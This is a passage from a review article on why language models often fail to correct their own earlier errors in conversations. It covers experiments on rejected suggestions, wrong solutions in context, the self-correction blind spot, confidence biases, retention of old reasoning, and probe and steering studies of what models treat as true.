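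Repeating the process lowered accuracy further. Accuracy in four of the models fell by 20.8 points after four different rejected suggestions, compared with 8.1 points after four clarifying messages.

The researchers then looked at answers that had been right without the suggestion and were wrong with it. Across ten models, 446 of 748 such answers (about 60%) contained the rejected content. In one case, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus and takes it back. Asked how much more Jairus earns, GPT-5.6 Luna calculates with $0.90 and answers $8 instead of $6. The 60% is an upper limit on how many of these errors came from using the rejected content, because the automatic check would also count a reply that mentions the content only to dismiss it.

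The experiment gives a reason to doubt that "I was wrong, it was 1937" fully undoes the effect of having said 1932. However, these suggestions were never the model's own claims, and the experiment doesn't test retraction by the model.

### Reasoning models with a wrong solution in view

Almost all the models in the running-total experiment replied without written reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each reply, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at the hundredth exchange stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

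Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets, covering competition math, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. The prompt included one or two wrong solutions, with an instruction to check each one before writing a new solution. The wrong solutions came from the open models that did best on each set, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved on some attempts but not others. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points.

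The table shows percent accuracy for five of the models. The math figures are averages over four competition sets totaling 60 problems.

| Model | Math, problem alone | Math, with a wrong solution | Science, problem alone | Science, with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
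| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 57.6 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 16.9 |

GPT-5 lost about three points, and two Gemini models lost about the same. GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy. Some of the Gemini figures are probably mistakes, because the paper gives both models identical scores in several places.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to see what models took from a wrong solution. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points, and the difference between two attempts is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Given 1, 2, 5 and 8, a wrong attempt might be (8 − 2) × 5 − 1, which makes 29. The right answer (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) keeps most of that structure, so staying close to a wrong attempt isn't always bad.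 The models' attempts were closer to the wrong solution when they had read it than when they hadn't, which means that they took over part of its structure even though they had to produce a new solution.

Even when the models were told that the solution was wrong and warned not to copy its answer, their accuracy still fell on most of the problem sets, with general knowledge as the exception.

The researchers also looked separately at replies in which a model had itself correctly judged the solution to be wrong. In these, the two Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than when given the problem alone. GPT-OSS-20B didn't recover. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, it scored 28.5% after correctly rejecting the wrong solution, compared with 51.9% when it had never seen one. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still,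 a model can evidently notice and point out an error but fail to fix it because the error still influences its next attempt.

Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B also did badly with its own. When the researchers repeatedly asked it to improve its latest answer, its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took the most common answer from separate attempts, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

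### Does reasoning cure the problem?

Qwen3 models with reasoning appear in both experiments, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. These models ignored a hundred wrong totals in one experiment, but a single wrong solution lowered their scores by many points in the other.

The tasks are very different, though. Adding one number is easy, and a model can recompute the total from the user's messages alone. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. (It isn't clear what the models did instead, since a correct total after a wrong one should count as a wrong addition under the paper's rule.) Cheng and colleagues used problems that good models often fail, gave the model complete and plausible wrong solutions, and told it to study them, so it couldn't follow the prompt while ignoring the solutions.

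The two papers agree more than their headlines suggest, since neither found that telling a model to check its work is a reliable defense. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck the running total at each step, but this barely helped the reasoning models, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Writing out the steps isn't enough either. Gemma 3 models that worked step by step still made more errors when their history contained more errors. They differed from the Qwen3 reasoning models in two ways that could matter. Reinforcement learning had trained the Qwen3 models to reason towards a right answer, which may make them less likely to simply continue the text. The software also deleted the Qwen3 models' old reasoning from the transcript but kept Gemma's. If the deletion is what protected Qwen3, the result may not hold for products that keep the reasoning,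 as Anthropic's recent larger models do by default.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning is only a partial cure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy to planted answers in Nam and colleagues' spatial problems even though it was reasoning. Those answers were bare numbers, so a reasoning model can be misled without seeing a complete wrong solution. But Gemini was limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens and might have resisted better with more. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on split math problems from 67.0% to 78.8%, and training against inertia then raised it to 92.0%, so reasoning alone had left much of the loss. GPT-4o also attributed more than 70% of the failures of o3 and GPT-5 mini, both reasoning models, to their own earlier replies.

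Both results can be right if reasoning protects a model mainly when the model can redo the work without using its old answer. GPT-5's small losses also suggest that a model strong enough to solve the problem from scratch relies less on the solution it is given. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by giving a model the same hard problem with either a wrong answer alone or a full wrong solution, and asking the model to check it in only half the cases.

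In an ordinary conversation, whether a model corrects an earlier error or builds on it can depend on what the user asks next. Suppose a reasoning model has said that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1937. If the user asks again when the bridge opened, the model can disregard its earlier reply and recall the correct year. If the user asks how old the bridge was when a storm hit, the easiest way to answer is to subtract 1932, the date already in the transcript, from the year of the storm.

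## Why models check their own statements less than other people's

Suppose a transcript contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", but the right year is 1937. A chat model will often point out the mistake if the user wrote the sentence, but may leave it alone if the model wrote it. Most experiments so far compared wrong replies with right ones or with none, so they couldn't show whether it matters who made the error. To test that, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only its apparent author.

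### The same error from the user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares two versions of each question. In one, the model's reply already begins with a wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In the paper's example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. The model stops after its own "The answer is 3", but when the user gives that answer, it replies that the sum is 2.

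Tsui measures the difference with a number called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model ends up answering correctly. On very easy questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the user had made the error and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. The blind spot would be zero if a model corrected both kinds of error equally often and 100% if it never corrected its own.

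Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the gap in accuracy is small. On a set of harder math problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18.1% of the time after the user's errors and 2.0% after its own. That is a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 89%. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 30 points but a blind spot of 34%.

Tsui's main test covered 14 open models, all running without reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of questions.

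| Type of error | Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| Mistakes that GPT-4.1 wrote into grade-school math solutions | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Real model errors in harder math solutions | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. In smaller tests, four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles.

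The two versions differ in more than who made the error, though. A user who sends a question with an answer seems to be inviting comment on the answer, and the model has to reply. When the wrong answer is in the model's own reply, that reply already looks complete, so the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the error's position in the conversation. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to end a reply once it contains an answer, which Yang and Jia saw in Llama-3.1-8B.

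### Learning to write "Wait"

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to train chat models. Most are polished answers, and few show someone making a mistake and fixing it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning examples are much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

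To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 short pieces of reasoning that contained errors and corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to 22%. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the training pieces weren't about math, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction. The drop in the blind spot slightly overstates the improvement, because accuracy after the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot on those problems would be 44%, not the 35% Tsui reports.

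Reasoning models, whose training includes far more correction, had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's. But a model with this training can still fail to correct itself when reasoning is turned off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off.

Adding a single word can also lead models to correct their own errors. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue, the average blind spot of the 14 models fell by 89.3%. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6% with "Wait", to 61.1% with "But" and to 60.2% with "However". The models had no extra training, so they must already have been able to make these corrections.

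However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it tests only whether "Wait" helps models correct wrong answers. A word that made a model doubt everything would score well but would turn some right answers into wrong ones in ordinary use. When researchers asked models to review a mix of right and wrong answers, the corrections and new mistakes sometimes cancelled out.

### Changing the role without changing the text

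Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's reply. The average difference between these two sets of activations gives a direction that reflects whose turn the error is in.

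Tsui then had the models continue from errors in their own replies while shifting the activations along this direction, towards the pattern for a user's message. This technique, called steering, leaves the text unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the grade-school problems.

| Model | Error in own reply | Same, with steering | Same, with a random shift | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
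| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 31.4% | 2.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 60.8% | 19.2% | 89.5% |

Steering closed about half the gap, while a random shift of the same size did almost nothing, so how a model represents the speaker's role affects whether it corrects an error. The strongest shift was sometimes too large. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose to 48.6% with a moderate shift but fell back to 27.3% with the strongest. At that strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting itself, as if its own text were a message from the user.

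"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that a second look usually follows such words.

### Why models catch so few of their real errors

The errors in these tests were all planted. Tsui also collected math and factual errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented a model's own error as the user's, the model reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set.

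This doesn't contradict the 64.5% figure, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 planted errors in the user's message and 28 in its own reply. The blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%, and it describes mostly errors the model is able to correct. Now suppose the model made the 100 errors itself. Tsui included only errors the model had left uncorrected, so its score on them in its own reply is zero by definition, and the formula would give 100% even if the model caught just one of them in the user's message. The useful number is how many of the 100 the model catches in the user's message, which might be eight.

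That number is low because a model's real errors tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge or skill to avoid them, and changing the apparent author doesn't provide either. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources of math problems, the share of errors that the models caught rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as the minimum share of errors that a model could have caught in its own reply. But a second try at a hard problem sometimes succeeds no matter who made the first, so some of these corrections may not be due to the change of author. The blind spot affects a large share of the errors that small models can fix, but they may be able to fix only a small share of the errors they make. Larger models know more, so these proportions could be quite different for them.

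### Stubborn and easily swayed

Models often back down when a user objects, even if they neglect to check their own statements. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both tendencies in the same model and measured them separately.

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 12B on questions that asked which of two latitudes was right for a city. After Gemma answered, it received a second message with advice from a made-up model and that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The transcript showed Gemma's first answer in half of the cases and "xx" in the other half.

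Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, Gemma never changed it.

The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence as the probability it assigned to each option. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase wasn't justified, because the answer came only from probabilities Gemma had already computed. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people choice-supportive bias.

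Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it. With its first answer hidden, it lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With the answer visible, the ratio was 2.0 after subtracting the confidence boost from seeing it. Gemma gave supporting advice nearly the right weight, at 1.095 times the correct amount.

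A worked example shows how the two biases combine. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

So it should become less confident but keep its answer. The correct drop is 0.17. The table applies the average biases to this case.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
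|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Change from the advice | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| Change from seeing its own answer | 0 | +0.21 |
| Final confidence | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Result | Switches | Keeps its answer |

A model can therefore look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on which bias is stronger. If nothing in the transcript contradicts its answer, only the boost applies, and the model keeps its answer. A strong enough objection outweighs the boost. On a question with two options, advice from a source that is right half the time is no better than a guess, but when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it usually switched to that source's answer unless its own confidence was above 77%.

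Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the boost. To test whether Gemma was just copying its old answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its reply with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still using the question. The boost was also about as strong for invented cities, whose latitudes Gemma could get only from the transcript, so it wasn't caused by the transcript overriding knowledge from training.

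When Gemma was told that the visible first answer came from a different model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer therefore no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. This is better evidence that authorship itself matters than the blind spot is, because the answer stayed in the same place in the conversation and only the description of its source changed.

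GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. But all of these tests used multiple-choice questions and a single exchange before the advice, and the advice came with an explicit accuracy rate, which real users rarely give.

### Repeated revision

A model's preference for its own text may also grow as it revises that text. Liangming Pan, a researcher at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues tested six models in four languages on translation, text generation and math. In each round, the model assessed its own output and then tried to improve it. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that all six favored their own output, and quotes Pan as saying that this self-bias "becomes stronger and stronger" with more rounds. The revisions often improved the wording but not the answer.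 Larger models were less biased and better at fixing their mistakes.

Suppose a model gives its first draft 7 out of 10, while outside judges give it 6. After three rounds of revision, the model gives the revised draft 9 and the judges still give it 6. The bias has grown from one point to three. This could happen even if the model doesn't favor its own work. In each round, it fixes only the faults it can detect, which raises its own rating but leaves the other faults in place.

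Pan's rounds are closer to a user's repeated requests to improve the same essay than to turns in an ordinary chat, where the model usually moves on to a new question.

### Has the model lost its reasons?

Reasoning models may have an additional reason to defend old answers. When a product strips old reasoning from the transcript, the model writes later replies seeing its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. The hypothesis is that the model defends the conclusion because it can't check that reasoning and assumes it was sound.

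A reasoning model that rereads its answer to a hard problem could be in the position of a doctor who takes over a patient and finds a diagnosis in the file but no test results or notes. If the diagnosis looks odd, the doctor may hesitate to overrule it, since the previous doctor may have known something important. Trusting the old answer may be sensible, because an answer that took thousands of tokens to work out is probably better than a quick second guess. This differs from Gemma's case, where the old answer contained no extra information.

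This is still only a hypothesis, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 and GPT-4o favored their own visible answers without having any hidden reasoning to lose. To test it directly, researchers would have to continue two copies of a conversation in which a reasoning model has made an error, one with the old reasoning kept and one with it deleted, and compare how often the model corrects itself. The closest experiments delete or rewrite the reasoning but measure something else.

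In the most closely related of these studies, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models tasks that took two to eight turns and required calling software tools. The researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the tool calls and results. The table shows how many tasks the models completed.

| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
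|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The other three models changed by about three points or less. Some models evidently depend on their old reasoning, while others hardly use it. A model may also be able to reconstruct reasoning that has been deleted. Qwen3-8B succeeded on one task both with its reasoning kept and with it deleted, though it made 6 tool calls in the first case and 410 in the second.

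Results can differ even for the same model and kind of task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3% to 5% on the same benchmark where Li and colleagues found no clear difference. Neither experiment measured how often a model withdrew an error.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, claims that carrying reasoning forward between steps "significantly enhances planning, self‑correction, and reliability" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It adds that many applications fail to do this with its M2 model, but it bases that on user feedback, not on a controlled comparison.

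Keeping the reasoning could also make things worse, because the transcript would contain a whole argument for the wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues found a math conversation where flawed reasoning stayed in the transcript for several rounds and led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible. Old reasoning can also affect how much a model reasons later. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers rewrote a model's earlier reasoning more compactly and at first changed nothing else. In one comparison, the model's new reasoning was 8.8% shorter on the first turn and 56.1% shorter by the third. If a model reasons less, it may also check less.

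### Which products keep the reasoning

Several developers have changed how they handle old reasoning, so the hypothesis now applies to fewer products. The table gives the rules for developers who build on these models.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | Left out by default |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Kept by default |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Kept if the application sends it back |
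| DeepSeek's models in thinking mode | Ignored if the model used no tools |

OpenAI also lets developers choose whether GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol receive the old reasoning. Researchers could test the hypothesis by changing this setting while keeping the model and conversation the same. Comparing an old model with a new one wouldn't work as well, because many other things changed between them.

Reasoning can still disappear from products that normally keep it. For example, GPT-5.6 can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. If an application switches models, which it may do without the user asking, the new model sees the old answers without the reasoning behind them. Claude's own app manages the old reasoning, and Anthropic tells users they don't need to do anything. DeepSeek ignores reasoning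 from turns without tools even if an application sends it back.

### From a short exchange to a long conversation

Most of these experiments use very short contexts. In Tsui's tests the error is in the reply that the model is still writing, and in Kumaran and colleagues' tests it is one message back. An error from forty messages ago shares one feature with each version of Tsui's tests. It is in the model's own turn, as in the version where models rarely corrected the error, but the model is starting a new reply, as in the version where they usually did. Tsui's results don't show which of these features matters more.

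Some experiments with longer exchanges suggest that a model's own replies have a special influence. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses the term "self-anchored drift" for cases where a model's final answer relies on what it said earlier rather than on the facts the user gave. But most experiments on this delete or replace the model's replies. They show that the replies do harm, but the same text might do just as much harm if the user had written it. Nam and colleagues compared the model's apparent replies with suggestions from the user and found mixed results. The replies had more influence on controversial questions, but the user's suggestions did more harm on coding and spatial problems.

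Models could correct fewer of their errors as a conversation grows without becoming more biased towards their own statements, as the invented figures below show.

| Share of errors corrected | After 2 messages | After 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 90% | 60% |
| Error in the model's reply | 45% | 30% |
| Blind spot | 50% | 50% |

After 200 messages, this model corrects a third fewer of its own errors and a third fewer of the user's, so the cause would be something that affects all old text, such as context length. If it had still corrected 90% of the user's errors but only 30% of its own, the blind spot would have grown to 67%, which would be evidence that the bias itself gets stronger.

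To find out which explanation is more accurate, researchers would need to put the same false statement in either a user's message or a model's reply, at several distances from the final question. The text in between would need to be identical in both versions and not comment on the error. Researchers would also need to vary how many of the model's other claims rely on the error, since a model that has based ten answers on a wrong year has more to correct than one that has mentioned it once.

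Even if the bias stayed constant, it would do more damage in a long conversation than in a short one. If a model leaves 60% of its errors uncorrected, the transcript will contain 6 uncorrected errors after the model has made 10, and 30 after it has made 50.

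## How a conversation can change what the model treats as true

A model can fail to retract a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to recognize the error. Yang and Jia tested models on wrong answers that the same models contradicted when asked separately. The three small models retracted at most about a quarter of these answers, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53%.

When a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, it might detect the mistake but not mention it, or it might treat the answer as correct at that moment, even though it would give her real birthplace if asked. The reply is the same in both cases, so Yang and Jia had to examine the model's internal activations to tell which explanation was right.

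### Reading the model at the moment of answering

A linear probe turns a token's activations, which are a list of numbers, into a single score by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. If the activations were 0.5, −1 and 2 and the weights were 2, 1 and 0.5, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations for each token at each of its 32 layers. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, in this case so that right answers score high and wrong ones low.

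Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, half of them wrong and none involving retraction. They then applied the probes just after a model had named its politician. The scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would later retract. Retracted answers tended to have low scores. Yang and Jia conclude that models usually fail to retract because they "believe" the wrong answer while giving it, where "believe" refers only to what the probe measures.

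Whether a model treats an answer as true is different from how uncertain it is about that answer. The researchers also tried to predict retraction from three measures of uncertainty, such as how much a model's answers varied when it answered the same question five times. Given one retracted answer and one that the model kept, these measures ranked the retracted one as more uncertain between 50.5% and 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

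### Steering the model towards "right" or "wrong"

Yang and Jia used steering, as Tsui had, to test whether this internal state causes retraction. They found the direction from the average activations for wrong answers to the average for right ones, then shifted the model's activations forward or backward along it at the last token of its answer. The table shows the results for questions about people's professions and birthplaces.

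| Model | Wrong answers retracted, no steering | Steered towards "right" | Steered towards "wrong" | Share of retractions justified when steered towards "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 0.7% | 92.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 1.3% | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 52.1% |

Steering along this direction could raise the retraction rate above 70% or lower it almost to zero. But about half of the answers in these tests were right, so a precision near 50% means that the steered models retracted right answers almost as often as wrong ones. Llama retracted roughly 87% of its right answers. Steering controls whether a model retracts, but it doesn't help the model tell which answers are wrong.

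Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Steering Llama towards "wrong" cut the share of its replies that ended right after the answer from 74% to 0.2%. If the model goes on to mention where the person was born, it may expose its own mistake. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer to make Llama continue, its retraction rate rose from 26% to 57% on these questions but stayed at about 14% on a set about celebrities and their parents.

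Steering also changed the attention weights on the answer and the value vectors, which determine what information later tokens take from it. With "is" added, Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the vectors from a steered run of Llama into an unsteered one. Copying the attention weights raised the retraction rate only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. Too little attention to the answer was therefore not Llama's main problem.

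Llama's activations did contain better information about its mistakes. A second probe, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers to these questions, told them apart 82% of the time. When the researchers used this probe to decide which way to steer, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified. (The second probe may partly have learned what kinds of answers Llama tends to get wrong.)

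The method had some effect on math too. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and applied the steering around the first mistaken token. Llama reached the right answer in 38% of cases when steered towards "wrong" and in 18% when steered towards "right". Since steering towards "right" also repaired some solutions, part of the gain probably came from disturbing the model at all.

The steering experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers tested only the probe, which still predicted retraction but less well. They left out reasoning models, which often retract answers while working but also explore alternatives needlessly. The study therefore explains a failure in small models that answer immediately, and its explanation may not apply to reasoning models.

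### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Yang and Jia took their readings in a model's first reply. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a similar probe through longer exchanges, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions. Some concerned general facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (meaning subjective experiences). At several points in a conversation, they added a question with each possible answer and had the probe score both. They summarized the scores as a margin:

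margin = sum over all questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

Suppose the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −1 on the qualia question. The researchers count "No" as right, so the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Yes", the question adds −2.5, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as truer.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's readings reversed. The probe might therefore have measured which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a stricter probe that had to score true answers higher both with and without the opposite-day messages.

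The stricter probe's readings still reversed in two other conversations. In one, from an earlier publication, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the readings reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for general facts. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

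| Questions | Right answers with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the result was similar when the researchers had it take part in a new version of the first. Merely mentioning strange ideas had less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them much less than the conversation did. Among smaller versions of Gemma, the 12-billion-parameter model showed a weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it made less use of the conversation.

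Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a review would undo the reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asks the model to report anything problematic in its replies, and the model criticizes them with examples. The readings on chakras moved back towards the right answers, but the margin didn't become positive. The margin for general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. The model's criticism was already in the transcript when they took these readings, so the experiment doesn't show that a request for review is enough.

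### Opinions and actions after more context

These were a few unusual conversations, tested mainly on one family of models. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more models on more ordinary activities, but measured only what the models said and did. They asked the model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, and asked again. The model either stated an opinion by supporting or opposing a position, or chose an action that implied one, such as ordering plastic utensils or an alternative.

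In the debates, two models argued opposing sides of safety questions or moral dilemmas. In the reading task, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows how often the second response differed from the first.

| Model | Opinion after debate | Action after debate | Opinion after reading | Action after reading |
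|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Some answers change by chance when a model gets the same question twice. Chance probably explains little of GPT-5's change of opinion after reading, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its opinions after doing its own web research on the same topics.

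When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude over ten rounds, their stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the exchange went on. When the models read conservative texts, their opinions generally changed more as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while progressive texts mostly changed their opinions early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move toward conservative views.

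Geng and colleagues then hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, which had no consistent effect. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it, but their figures only partly support this. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its opinion in 90% of cases after reading a full conservative text, in 77% after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, and in 90% after reading the 50 most relevant. A few relevant sentences can therefore produce most of the effect, although the rest of the text can also produce it without them.

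Many of these questions have no agreed right answer, and changing your mind after a good argument isn't an error. The experiment shows that context can change a model's position, but it doesn't test whether the model gets worse at noticing false statements.

### From a changed reading to a missing correction

Together, these results suggest another reason correction might fail in a long conversation. If a model retracts an answer only when something in its activations marks the answer as wrong, and a conversation can reverse that mark, the model may stop correcting errors it would reject in a new conversation. Researchers have tested parts of this argument but not all of it.

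| Step | Evidence | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A "wrong" reading leads to retraction | Probes and steering, by Yang and Jia | Single questions, with steering in 7–8B models |
| A conversation can reverse the reading | Probes, by Lampinen and colleagues | A few conversations, in Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| The reversed reading then prevents retraction | No direct test in either study | – |

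Yang and Jia measured readings and retractions together, but not in a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues measured readings and answers over a conversation, but not whether the model retracted anything. The two studies also used different models, and the clearest reversals occurred in models larger than the ones Yang and Jia steered.

Yang and Jia put a false sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace before an unrelated question, and Llama then retracted 47% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. But rewording the question without adding anything false gave retraction rates of 6% and 46%, so the false sentence may not have caused the increase.

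An error that the model treats as true could also affect its later claims. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), researchers shifted the activations for a premise along a "belief direction", and related conclusions moved along it too. So a model that treats 1932 as the year a bridge opened may be more likely to treat an age calculated from that date as true. The study also found that context irrelevant to a statement's truth had a sizeable effect on the statement's probe readings.

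A model may also correct itself without an earlier warning in its activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B into writing off-topic text, then gave the start of that text to an unsteered copy as the beginning of its own reply. The copy corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. Since reading the text was enough to prompt these corrections, a model that rereads its old answer at a later turn might also notice a mistake that it missed while writing.

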